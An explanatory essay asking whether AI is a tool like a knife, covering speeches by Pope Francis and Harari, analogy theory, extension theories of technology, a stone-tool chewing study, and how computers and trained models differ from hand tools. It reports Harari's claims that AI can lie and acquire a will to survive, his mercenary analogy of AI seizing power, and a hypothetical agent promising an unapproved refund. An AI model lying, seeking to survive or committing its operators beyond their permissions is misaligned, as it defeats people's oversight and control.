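# Are computers tools like knives? Where tool analogies for AI hold and where they fail

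## The claim that a computer is like a knife, and the reply

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing concerned with systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a text, diagnosing an illness or writing software. People have long disagreed about whether these systems are tools or agents. On the tool view, AI systems are instruments, and the people who make and use them decide what effects they have. On the agent view, some AI systems select actions themselves, so conclusions that are true of ordinary tools don't hold for them. Both sides often use the knife as an example, probably because everyone has used one and knows it can hurt people.

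The everyday view is that AI is a tool. Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, complains of constantly hearing that AI is just a tool and that only how people use it matters. The piece found so many readers that it now ranks among the top two results for some searches on the phrase. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, describes a wider range of views. Some people see a powerful tool for the workplace, some trust AI as an assistant or companion, and some see a threat to their livelihood.

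### Two speeches about a knife

In June 2024, Pope Francis was a guest at a meeting in southern Italy of the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. In his prepared address, *An exciting and fearsome tool*, Francis (2024) called AI "above all else a tool" and said that, as with every earlier tool, its benefit or harm would depend on its use. His examples were flint knives, which early humans used to cut hides for clothing and also to kill each other, and nuclear fusion, which could supply clean energy or reduce the planet to ash.

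Francis qualified the comparison almost at once, calling AI a tool "sui generis", or of its own kind. A knife stays under its user's control, whereas an AI system can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow it, "make choices independent of the person" in pursuing its goal. Francis said machines could make choices, but he reserved the word "decision" for human beings. He added that neither the users nor the programmers of advanced AI will fully control whether it does good. He therefore argued that decisions must remain with people and that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being.

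Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, also compared AI to a knife at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari said that you decide whether to use an ordinary knife on a salad or on a person, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". Harari added that AI can "invent new kinds of knives" and can lie. Harari used the comparison to lead up to a question about legal persons. Some countries already give that status to companies, rivers or gods, but in practice humans make the decisions for them. Harari said AI systems will soon be able to manage a bank account or run a corporation with no human executive, so each country must decide whether to recognise them as legal persons.

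In the discussion afterwards, recorded in the World Economic Forum's video *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari compared AI to a mercenary instead of a knife. In his example, a king of the Britons hired Anglo-Saxon fighters against the Picts and the Scots. The fighters won, noticed that the country was rich and its people disunited, and took it. Harari argued that leaders understand that mercenaries have minds of their own, yet expect AI simply to fight their wars for them. He said that "if they can think, they are agents".

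Francis and Harari disagree more about what to call the machines than about what they do. Both hold that a knife leaves everything to its user and that some AI systems do not. Harari's own term for AI has changed from "tool" to "agent", though in both of the statements below he says it can make decisions by itself. Taylor (2023), in *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*, reported Harari telling a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", unlike the atom bomb, which a human decided to drop on Hiroshima. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a later essay about the book *Nexus*, Harari compares AI with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but not write a new commentary on it, and concludes that AI is an agent.

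### Defenders of the word "tool"

Harari made the claim on the American television programme *The Daily Show* before he made it in Davos. Margaryan (2025) replied directly to the earlier version in *AI is not an agent*, calling it a mistaken but increasingly dominant way of thinking and sorting the public debate into three framings.

Some people frame AI as a competitor and expect it to displace human work, creativity and eventually power. Margaryan places Harari in this group. The objection to this framing is that it takes agency from people and credits it to machines, when that agency passes to whoever designs and controls the machines. Others frame AI as a collaborator, a partner to a human who stays "in the loop". Margaryan replies that collaboration requires parties of similar status who are capable of comparable intentions and responsibility, and that current AI systems do not qualify.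 The third framing treats AI as a tool, which a person uses to act on something for their own purposes. Margaryan defends this framing by arguing that an agent acts with forethought and intention and reflects on its own conduct, which machines cannot do at present.

The claim is partly a description of machines and partly a recommendation. Margaryan writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control" and that the words people choose affect how they design and regulate it. Nobody has to argue that a knife should remain under its user's control, so the recommendation seems to imply that AI could escape human control in a way a knife could not.

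Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who works on how people interact with computers, holds that any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)", because only people have goals and intentions (*Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, 2026). In a reply published in the same paper, Chirag Shah, a researcher on information seeking, accepts this as an account of what AI is but thinks it may understate the practical stakes. In Shah's view, AI systems, unlike hammers, change what their users believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit for knowing something, because people deploy these systems as if they had agency.

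Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a 2025 conference that Excel, Word and web browsers are tools because people use them, whereas AI is a worker that uses tools itself. In a robotaxi, he said, the AI is the chauffeur and the car is its tool. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly objects in *Jet Planes for the Mind* (2025) that, by this test, Amazon's website has been a worker for years, since it calls on other programs to calculate tax and take payment, and sends instructions to warehouse robots and delivery drivers. O'Reilly concedes that AI copes with novel situations better than such software and makes "independent choices in how to do it". But a human starts it, wants the result and judges whether the work is good.

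Huang has also described AI as a tool. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported him reassuring anxious workers that chatbots and AI agents are simply instruments for getting their jobs done. The conference speech was for a different audience and was about how large the AI market could become, while the reassurance was about fear of losing work.

### What the words cover

People disagree about this partly because they have different objects in mind. A hand tool, such as a knife, works only while a person guides it. A machine, such as a washing machine, carries out a task once someone has started it, without a person guiding each movement. A program is a set of instructions that a computer follows. In a traditional program, a programmer wrote every rule. A trained model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training process adjusts to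 fit data or rewards. An AI agent is a trained model that someone has set up to pursue a task over many steps, choosing actions and using other software. An agent asked to book a holiday might search for flights, compare prices and fill in the forms.

The word "tool" also has a much wider sense. The Open University's course material *Tools and machines* defines a tool as "any device that helps with the accomplishment of a task". Every item in the previous paragraph, including the AI agent, is a tool by that definition. But the definition doesn't specify who or what guides the device, so nothing about control follows from it.

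"Agent" also has broader and narrower meanings. Shneiderman notes that some definitions include any process with an input and an output, while others describe something like a butler or a travel agent. Shneiderman quotes Shah and the computer scientist Ryen White, who define an agent as an "autonomous entity or program" that takes a user's instructions and carries out tasks on that user's behalf. Margaryan sets a much stricter standard, requiring an agent to act with forethought and reflect on the action afterwards. A person can therefore say without contradiction that an AI agent is a tool in the Open University's sense but not an agent in Margaryan's.

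### How an argument from analogy works

Nobody says that AI is like a knife merely to note a resemblance. The comparison is the first step of an argument from analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form:

1. The source, S, resembles the target, T, in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. Therefore T has Q as well, or something similar to Q.

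Here S is the knife, T is an AI system, and Q might be "its user controls it". The premises can be true even if the conclusion is false. At best, the resemblance gives the conclusion some support, and it is hard to say how much.

Counting resemblances does not show whether an analogy holds, because a real resemblance can be irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

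The shared features must be relevant to Q. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, required that no essential property of the source turn out to be missing from the target. Physicists had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, which is conserved. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable on Hesse's account. According to the encyclopedia, her rule is too strict as it stands, because which properties are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. Paul Bartha's later account incorporates this dependence. One first states why the source has Q, then checks whether the target lacks anything required by that explanation. If it does, there is a critical disanalogy and the inference fails.

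Courts often reason this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The harm was foreseeable, and the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about its defects. The rule depended on the chance to inspect, so it didn't matter that a crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does.

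We can apply the same procedure to the knife. Knives and AI systems are alike in that people design them, sell them and buy them for their own purposes. But the user of a knife controls it because the blade goes only where a hand moves it. That explanation does not apply to an AI system that selects steps no person selected, so anyone who says its user is in control needs a different reason. There may well be one, since a user might control the system through permissions, supervision or an off switch.

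Harari's comparison of AI to mercenaries should be examined in the same way. The hired soldiers in the story rebelled because they wanted the country for themselves, so the comparison applies to AI only to the extent that AI systems have something that functions like that desire.

### Four conclusions from one comparison

People who compare AI to a knife usually want to draw one of four conclusions. Each conclusion is true of knives for a different reason, so one may hold for AI even if another does not. For example, a dog has its own aims and its owner does not control its every movement, but in many legal systems the owner is still responsible if it bites someone.

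1. The user controls it. A knife cuts while someone pushes it and stops when they stop. Francis denies that this holds for AI systems designed to make choices. O'Reilly keeps a reduced version, in which the person controls what the system works on and the system settles some of the method.

2. It has no aims of its own. Nothing inside a knife could favour one outcome over another. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values*, takes that title from the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and applies it to AI, whose values on this account are those of the people who build and deploy it. Harari said the reverse in Davos, that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive".

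3. It is neutral between good and bad uses. The same flint cuts hides and kills people. This is the thought behind the slogan that Elavsky objects to, and Francis, having used the flint to make the point, says later in the same address that "no innovation is neutral".

4. The user answers for the result. After a stabbing, the police look for whoever held the knife. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, written during a wave of warnings about human extinction, takes a similar line about danger: the thing to fear is people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. With a knife, the person who holds it is also the one who chose the act and could see what would come of it. With an AI agent these may be different people, since one company trains the model, another builds it into a product, and a customer types the request.

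## What it means for a tool to extend a human capacity

People who call AI a tool sometimes add that it extends the mind, much as a knife extends the teeth. An extension is anything outside the body that strengthens a person's abilities or gives them a new one. The idea is reassuring because an extension seems to belong to the person it extends. It is also much older than computers, and researchers have measured the effect for knives.

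### From the axe to the telegraph

Ernst Kapp, a German émigré, read Hegel in rural Texas in the mid-nineteenth century. According to *Operations of Culture*, an essay on Kapp's influence, the resulting book was arguably the first philosophy of technology. In that book, *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877, reprinted in part in 2013), Kapp argued that artefacts are, without exception, copies of parts of the body. The bent finger becomes a hook and the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl. One of his illustrations, included with the English *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018), pairs an American axe with a human arm. Kapp called this process organ projection and thought it was unconscious, so that people often notice the likeness only after they have made the tool. He held that telegraph cables were literally the nerves of humanity, and that the state was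 a projection of the whole body.

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall put the idea more loosely in *The Silent Language* (1959), in a passage Kuhns reprints in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*. Hall traces weapons from "the teeth and the fist" to the atom bomb. He says that houses and clothing extend the body's control of its temperature, that money extends and stores labour, and that all man-made things can be treated as extensions in the same way.

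Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist, cited part of Hall's passage in 1962 and built his best-known book, *Understanding Media* (1964), on the idea. In it, he describes weapons as extensions of "hands, nails, and teeth". An arrow extends the hand and the arm, and a rifle extends the eye and the teeth. Electric technology, in his view, instead extends the central nervous system. He expected a last stage in which technology would simulate consciousness itself. In another passage quoted in the dictionary, he calls any technology "an extension or self-amputation of our physical bodies" and says it upsets the balance among the remaining organs.

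Kapp thought a tool could take its proper form only from the organ whose power it increases, so on his account a knife must resemble an organ in shape to extend a human capacity. For McLuhan, it only has to do an organ's work faster or with more force.

### How much chewing a stone knife saves

*Homo erectus*, which lived about two million years ago, had a bigger brain and body than earlier members of the human family and so needed more energy, yet it had smaller teeth, weaker chewing muscles and a smaller gut. Cooking would help to explain this, but it was apparently uncommon until about 500,000 years ago. *Impact of meat and Lower Palaeolithic food processing techniques on chewing* (Zink and Lieberman, 2016) tested whether eating meat and preparing food with stone tools could have made these changes possible.

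Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman, both then at Harvard, fed volunteers carrots, beets, yams and goat, which is tough like wild game. According to Live Science's *Nom Nom! Paleo Diet Helped Humans Evolve Speech*, the volunteers wore electrodes on their faces and first bit on a sensor at different strengths, so that the researchers could later convert muscle activity into force. The food came in raw lumps, sliced, pounded or roasted. In some trials the volunteers chewed until they were ready to swallow, then spat the food out. Zink spread the pieces on a tray, photographed them and measured their size, as Harvard Gazette's *Big gains in better chewing* (2016) reports. The samples were small, with fourteen people eating the vegetables and ten eating the goat, according to KVPR's *Chew On This* (2016).

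The researchers then estimated what the differences would add up to over a year, starting from a diet of raw, unprocessed plants.

| Change | Number of chews | Total chewing force | Size of chewed meat pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making meat one-third of the diet | 13% fewer | 15% less | not applicable |
| Then slicing the meat and pounding the roots | a further 5% fewer | a further 12% less | 41% smaller |
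| Both changes together | 17% fewer | 26% less | 41% smaller |

The 13% reduction comes to nearly 2 million chews a year, which implies a starting point of about 15 million. Eating meat and using tools together eliminate about 2.5 million. KVPR attributes all of these to having a sharp stone, but most come from eating meat, which takes fewer chews per calorie than raw roots do. Tools account for a larger share of the reduction in chewing force, nearly as much as meat does. These figures probably understate the tools' contribution, because cut marks on old bones suggest that early humans also used stone flakes to get meat off the carcass, and nobody measured that benefit.

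Slicing raw goat reduced the muscular effort of eating a mouthful by about 32%, but slicing vegetables had no measurable effect. Pounding made raw vegetables about 9% less effort to eat per mouthful and had no measurable effect on the goat. The shape of human teeth probably explains the difference. Lieberman told Live Science that a dog's teeth act like scissors, whereas ours are "like mortars and pestles". Volunteers who chewed an unsliced piece of goat forty times still had one large lump in their mouths.

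A pounding stone does more of what human back teeth already do, while a knife slices, which they do badly. *Mechanical and Thermal Food Processing Effects on Mastication and Cranio-Dental Morphology* (Zink 2013), a dissertation, found that slicing and pounding made tubers less tough but left the toughness of meat unchanged. "The knife extends the teeth" is true if it means that people with knives can eat things that teeth alone can't manage, but less accurate if it means that a knife is a stronger tooth.

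The effect of easier chewing on evolution is more speculative. Zink and Lieberman think tools and meat probably removed the need for large teeth rather than directly favouring small ones. This would have let selection shrink the face for other purposes, such as speech. Richard Wrangham, the anthropologist who proposed that cooking drove the change, told The New York Times (2016) that there is no evidence of early humans pounding tubers. In the same article, the anthropologist Kenneth Sayers pointed out that chewing is only part of the effort of eating, since early humans also had to get their food.

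Later work has mostly supported the hypothesis. *Bite force production and the origin of Homo*, a study of the mechanics of fossil skulls, found that *Homo habilis*, which predates *Homo erectus*, was already unsuited to forceful chewing with its back teeth. That points to an early change in diet or food preparation, though not to stone tools in particular. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, calls the chewing experiment the only prominent example of its kind for teeth and jaws. Key adds that once people had smaller teeth, they may have had to keep processing their food. *Paranthropus*, a related group, also seems to have made stone tools but kept its large teeth, so tools alone were evidently not enough to make teeth smaller.

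If Key is right about this dependence, McLuhan's word "self-amputation" fits the knife better than one might expect. An extension can leave its owners less able to do without it, even when they fully control it every time they use it.

### Lamps, nets and Brey's thesis

In *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (2000), the philosopher Philip Brey examines whether any version of the extension idea survives its counterexamples. He begins with Kapp's claim that tools resemble parts of the body, which is the easiest to refute. Fishing nets, books and telephones don't look like any part of the body. Comparing a net to webbed fingers is weak support for the claim, because anything resembles anything else in some respect, and it is hard to believe that an organ inspired the net.

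McLuhan's claim that artefacts copy organs fits the telephone, which does some of what an ear does. The electric lamp is a problem for the claim, because no human organ gives off even a modest amount of light. Explosives, electromagnets and roads have no counterpart in the body either. Brey argues that the claim becomes empty if the shared function is as abstract as "transform matter", which both an ioniser and a hand do.

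Brey also considers David Rothenberg's *Hand's End* (1993). Rothenberg held that technology can extend only those faculties whose workings we understand mechanically, which excludes judgement and morality. He also held that technology primarily extends human intention. Brey has trouble making sense of the idea that an intention can be extended, and notes that Rothenberg's view would then be a theory about the will rather than human faculties. But Brey thinks Rothenberg was close to something correct.

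Brey avoids this problem by saying that technology extends the means by which people carry out their intentions. Everyone starts with a natural set of means, the bodily and mental faculties under their control, and his extension thesis is that all artefacts add to this set. If you want an apple that hangs ten feet above you in a tree you can't climb, your body alone isn't enough, but a ladder or a long stick lets you reach it. The ladder doesn't have to resemble a leg in shape or function to count as an extension, so the lamp is no longer a counterexample. A banknote works only because people agree to treat it as money, but it also qualifies, since it lets its holder do something new.

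Within this broad class, Brey separates artefacts that do something no organ does, such as lighters and magnets, from artefacts that share a function with an organ. The second kind can be related to the organ in three ways:

- An artefact replaces an organ if it makes the organ unnecessary for the purpose. A driver doesn't use their legs as a means of transport.
- It supplements an organ if both do the same work side by side, as clothing and skin both keep the body warm.
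- It enhances an organ if the two work as one unit that is more powerful than the organ alone. A telescope needs an eye behind it. An infrared detector doesn't, so it isn't an enhancement of the eye.

A tool doesn't enhance a body part just by working together with it. A saw is useless without an arm, but Brey denies that it amplifies the arm, since an arm can't saw at all. By the same reasoning, a knife doesn't amplify the hand that holds it. A knife can replace the front teeth for biting off a piece of food, and it can also cut things that no tooth could.

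### A calculator, a search engine and an AI agent

In Brey's calculator example, the user has to know which operations to perform and in what order, and the device carries them out, so Brey attributes the calculation to the two as a unit. Described this way, the calculator seems to enhance the user's ability to calculate. But if the task is only to multiply 347 by 29, it replaces mental arithmetic altogether. Whether it counts as enhancement or replacement depends on how much of the work one includes in the task, though the user supplies the method in both cases.

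A search engine supplements memory when it finds the name of an actor you half remember. It can also find a page you have never heard of among millions, which no memory could do. Using one shifts some of the work of selection to the software. You choose the query and which results to read, but the software ranks the results, and few people could explain how.

An AI agent can have any of these relations to a person's abilities. When someone drafts a letter with an agent, rejecting some sentences and rewriting others, the two work as a unit and the agent enhances the person's writing. When an agent books a holiday from a one-line instruction, it replaces the person's searching, comparing and most of their planning. When it writes a program for someone who can't program, it gives them an ability they never had. All three are extensions by Brey's definition because the person can carry out an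 intention more easily or for the first time.

Users no longer have to supply the method, as they did with a calculator. A person can ask an AI agent for a holiday under a certain price, and the agent works out the steps. Brey's thesis doesn't account for this difference because it concerns only whether people have gained a means to their ends, not how much of the means they had to specify.

AI also challenges Rothenberg's view that technology can extend a human faculty only if we know mechanically how that faculty works. Developers can train a model on examples of medical diagnoses without being able to write down how a doctor reaches them. People disagree about whether such a model exercises judgement, but it does work that used to require human judgement.

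Generative AI, which produces text or images, also makes it harder to say what the user intended. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for processes between creation directed from within a person and extension by things outside. A writer who accepts a sentence suggested by the software didn't intend it beforehand, but she may well endorse it once she sees it, and her next paragraph may then go somewhere she hadn't planned. Rothenberg had already noticed that artefacts can modify our intentions and create new ones. If the software helps to form an intention, it is less clear that it merely adds to the means of carrying one out.

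It isn't always clear whom an artefact extends. McLuhan asked, "Who owns your extended eyes?" Brey observes that a seat belt protects the driver from injury and the insurer from financial loss, and that jeans with a large logo serve both the wearer and the manufacturer. A search engine that shows advertisements extends both its user and the company that runs it.

### The extended mind

Some philosophers go further than Brey and say that an outside object can be part of a person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in 1998 with a story that *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells. Inga and Otto both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has dementia and writes new information in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue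 that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. On their view, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even when he isn't looking at the page, just as Inga believes it when she is thinking about something else.

The rule behind the story is the parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes. Under this principle, we should call a process outside the head part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it that "were it done in the head". To qualify, a device has to meet certain conditions, and *Enacting Media* gives reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility as examples.

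A calculator that someone always carries and never doubts might meet these conditions. A search engine is accessible and fairly reliable, but its results change from week to week, and a careful user checks them. Inga doesn't use her memory that way, nor does Otto use the notebook he wrote himself that way. An AI agent that answers from sources its user has never seen, and sometimes gets things wrong, is even less like the notebook. The agent could become more like the notebook if people learned to rely on it without checking, although that might be unwise.

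The main objection to the extended mind comes from supporters of embedded cognition. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, they agree that people think with the help of things around them but deny that these things are literally parts of the mind. They can accept that Otto relies on the notebook and couldn't find the museum without it, without concluding that the notebook remembers anything or that Otto has a belief about where the museum is before he reads the page. The dispute is hard to settle by observation because both sides expect Otto to behave the same way.

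AI agents also raise the question of whose mind is being extended. Clark has held that in extended thinking the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element". This describes Otto well, since the notebook does nothing until he opens it. It is less obviously true of someone who types one sentence and leaves an agent to work for an hour. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges Clark's assumption and suggests that people can also serve as extensions of a machine's cognition. An agent that asks a person to read a blurred label and then continues its task would be a small example.

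Even if Clark and Chalmers are right and an AI agent can be part of its user's mind, it doesn't follow that the user controls the agent. Brey mentions that people recognise faces and associate ideas automatically. These processes still take place in their own minds, as do thoughts they didn't choose and would rather not have had.

### Hired experts and trained animals

In Brey's account, a stone picked up in the woods or an ox can extend a person, just as an artefact can. Brey describes training an animal as imposing one's will on it with rewards and punishments until it becomes a useful means to an end.

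Other people can also extend a person's capacities. Brey imagines a landlord who can't work out how many pounds of rice he needs to plant his fields. The expert he hires to do the calculation extends his mental abilities, and the labourers he hires to plant the rice extend his physical ones. A larger example is what the historian Lewis Mumford called a megamachine, in which a single monarch commands a vast number of people to build pyramids or fight wars.

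In the chewing experiment, for example, Zink sliced the goat for the volunteers, so their jaws had less work to do because another person had used a knife. If extending the teeth means reducing the effort of chewing, then a cook extends them as much as a blade does.

So even if AI extends us, that doesn't support comparing it with a knife. An argument from analogy needs a shared feature that explains the conclusion, and extension doesn't explain the four conclusions that people draw from the knife. The hired expert extends the landlord in just the sense that Brey defines, yet all four are false of him. The landlord doesn't guide the steps of the calculation. The expert has his own aims, such as getting paid, and might refuse to help with a fraud, which a knife can't do. If he is careless and the crop fails, people will blame him at least as much as the landlord.

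A defender of the tool view can answer that the expert still works for the landlord's purpose. The landlord wanted the rice planted and can dismiss the expert if the answer looks wrong. O'Reilly takes a similar position on AI, in which a person starts the work, wants the result and judges it. This is reasonable, but it describes an employer, and employers need ways of supervising people that the owner of a knife does not. The landlord is also badly placed to judge the answer, because he hired the expert to do a sum he couldn't do himself. A person who asks an AI agent for a program they couldn't have written is in the same position, unless they can test whether the program works.

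None of this proves that AI agents are like hired experts. They may lack an expert's wages, loyalties and legal standing, and Brey's definition also covers simple devices. In a footnote, he borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour of a hotel owner who wants the front door kept shut. She can train the guests to close it, appoint a porter or install a mechanical door closer. Each extends her, and any of them serves her purpose as long as the door stays shut. But a porter might hold the door open for a guest with heavy bags or leave to look for a taxi, and the owner would have to allow for that, as she wouldn't with a door closer.

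## How a computer differs from a hand tool

The hotel owner's door closer already differs from a knife because it shuts the door without anyone operating it. A computer also works unattended, and it can switch jobs when someone changes its program. If that program is a trained model, nobody has written out how it should do the job.

An example from the post room of an imaginary water company shows what each difference changes. A clerk opens the envelopes with a paper knife, reads the letters and puts each one in a tray marked "billing", "repairs" or "other". One customer writes, "My bill has doubled and there's a wet patch in the garden." The clerk realises that a pipe has probably burst and puts the letter in the repairs tray. Someone chose the three trays in advance, but the clerk has to read the letter to work out where it belongs.

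### Machines that run without guidance

Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that the source of power doesn't distinguish a machine from a tool. By a common definition at the time, a person powered a tool, while an animal, wind or water powered a machine. An ox-drawn plough would then be a machine, while Claussen's circular loom, on which one worker wove 96,000 picks (passes of the crosswise thread) a minute, would be a tool until someone attached it to a steam engine.

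Marx distinguished machines from hand tools by what guides the part that does the work. He defined a machine as a mechanism that, once in motion, uses its own tools to do what a worker used to do with similar ones. The tools may hardly change, and one of his examples is the knives in a chopping machine. A person may still turn the crank but no longer guides the blade, so the worker's two hands no longer limit how many tools can run at once. Marx wrote that spinners who could manage two threads at once were "almost as scarce as two-headed men", but the spinning jenny had 12 to 18 spindles from the start.

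He also describes a machine for making envelopes. Previously, one worker folded the paper, another put on the gum, and others dealt with the flap and the design embossed on it. The machine did all these jobs at once and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour.

The water company could buy a machine that slits envelopes open. Someone would have to set the envelope size and the depth of the cut beforehand, whereas a clerk adjusts to each envelope by feel. If a cheque is up against the top edge, the clerk will probably notice, but the machine will cut it in two. The clerk's job would become what Marx describes as watching the machine and correcting its mistakes.

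Some machines of Marx's time also responded to events. Marx mentions a device that stopped a power loom as soon as the bobbin ran out of thread. An engineer had foreseen that this would happen and built a part to handle it, and each additional response would have needed another part.

### One machine that can imitate any other

To prove that no mechanical method can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable, the mathematician Alan Turing first had to define a mechanical method. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined a machine that reads a paper tape one square at a time. Each square is blank or holds a symbol, and the machine is in one of a finite number of conditions. Its condition and the contents of the current square determine what it does next. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right,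 and change its condition.

A table of these steps describes the machine completely. Turing's first example starts on a blank tape and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving a gap after each digit:

| Condition | What the machine does | Next condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prints 0 and moves right | 2 |
| 2 | moves right | 3 |
| 3 | prints 1 and moves right | 4 |
| 4 | moves right | 1 |

Turing then gave every condition, symbol and movement a code, so that a whole table becomes a single number. The table above becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Since a machine's description is then a string of symbols, it can be written on another machine's tape.

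Turing designed one machine, the universal machine, to use such descriptions. It starts with another machine's description on its tape and prints whatever that machine would have printed. It keeps a record of the other machine's tape and condition. It finds the instruction in the description that fits them, updates the record to show the result of that instruction, and repeats the process.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that, in modern terms, the description is a program and the universal machine is a computer. Turing concluded in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new computing job.

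A knife can open a letter, spread butter and even turn a screw, but its shape limits its uses. The same computer can sort letters in the morning and calculate wages in the afternoon without any change to its parts. Much of what it does therefore depends on a programmer, who may be neither the computer's maker nor its user.

AI products can be general in a similar way. *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) surveyed 443 designers, nearly half of them in Iran, about the AI they used in four phases of their work. General-purpose chat programs were the most used in three of the phases, even though 64 of the 73 AI tools in the study were specialised.

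Programs also contain conditional instructions, which make the next step depend on the data. Turing gives the example of a mother who wants her son Tommy to go to the cobbler's every morning to see if her shoes are ready. Instead of asking him each day, she can put up one notice in the hall that tells him to go, and to destroy the notice once he has brought the shoes home, so the number of visits depends on when the cobbler finishes.

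The water company can do the same with its post, once it has scanned the letters. A programmer writes rules that send letters containing "leak", "burst" or "flood" to repairs, any other letters containing "bill" or "payment" to billing, and the rest to "other". The program can sort thousands of letters overnight. But the customer with the wet patch mentioned a bill and used none of the repair words, so the letter goes to billing and the pipe keeps leaking. The programmer can find the faulty rule in a minute and add "wet patch" to it, but the next customer may write "soggy lawn", which the rule would also miss.

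The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described this limitation in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He wrote that the course of a computation could depend on results along the way, but that "all the alternatives must be foreseen in advance". If something unforeseen came up, the process stopped until someone extended the program. The post-room program doesn't stop, but only because the programmer picked a tray for letters that fitted no rule. They could instead have made it wait for a clerk. Turing's 1936 paper allows for this with "choice machines", which halt at certain points until an operator chooses how they should continue.

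### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Instead of writing rules, the company can train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to put things into categories. Suppose it has 20,000 old letters and a record of the tray in which a clerk put each one. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that there are only two trays, billing and repairs. The program gives every word a number, called a weight, which starts at zero. It adds up the weights of the words in a letter to get a score, s, and converts the score into a probability, p, that the letter belongs in repairs:

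p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the first old letter contains the words "wet", "patch" and "driveway", its score is 0 and p is 0.5. The clerk put this letter in repairs, so the correct value is 1 and the error is 0.5. The program then raises the weight of each word in the letter by a small fraction of the error. If that fraction is a tenth, each weight rises by 0.05, the letter's score becomes 0.15 and p rises to about 0.54. For a billing letter the correct value is 0, so the same procedure lowers the weights.

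After many passes through the letters, "wet" might have a weight of 1.5, "patch" 0.9, "garden" 0.4, "doubled" −0.3 and "bill" −1.2. The letter about the wet patch, which is new to the program, scores 1.3. This gives a probability of about 0.79, so the program sends the letter to repairs, even though no programmer wrote a rule about wet patches.

Anyone can read the weights of such a small model and see that "wet" and "patch" outweighed "bill". Large language models, which produce text, have billions of weights arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. During training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and the training program works back through the layers from the model's mistakes to adjust the weights. A single weight can affect a vast number of outputs and isn't tied to one word as it is in the small model.

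The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that the patterns a network uses internally are often obscure, even though the mathematics is not mysterious. Some patterns may match no human concept, and researchers can give others a rough label without understanding exactly what they do. A developer can therefore list every number that went into an output and still be unable to explain why the model produced it. When a written rule gives an odd result, you can ask the programmer what the rule was for, but nobody had a purpose in mind for an individual weight.

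In 1950 Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had suggested in an unpublished 1948 report that machines might show initiative if nobody had consciously designed the procedure they followed.

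The water company still chooses the trays, the example letters, what counts as an error, and how high the probability must be for a letter to skip a clerk's check, all before the classifier runs. It may also pass on habits it never chose. If the clerks used to put letters from one housing estate in "other" because they found them tiresome, the classifier will probably do the same.

The classifier may also mishandle rare letters. Farrell and Shalizi point out that training a model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in unusual situations, and that the model may give no sign that it is in one. A letter about tap water that smells of diesel is urgent, but if the old letters include nothing similar, the classifier might send it to billing and assign that choice a high probability.

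Finally, the company could set up an AI agent. A manager gives a trained model access to customer accounts, the repair calendar and email, and tells it to deal with the post. When the letter about the wet patch arrives, the agent looks up the account, finds that water use doubled in March and books an engineer for Thursday. It then sends the customer an apology and promises to refund the extra cost.

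The manager set the agent's purpose and permissions, and perhaps a spending limit or a rule about when to ask a person. Nobody at the company chose Thursday, wrote the apology or considered whether to offer this customer a refund. People disagree about whether these steps count as decisions, but the manager has to read the agent's email to find out what the company has promised.

### Computers as aids to thought

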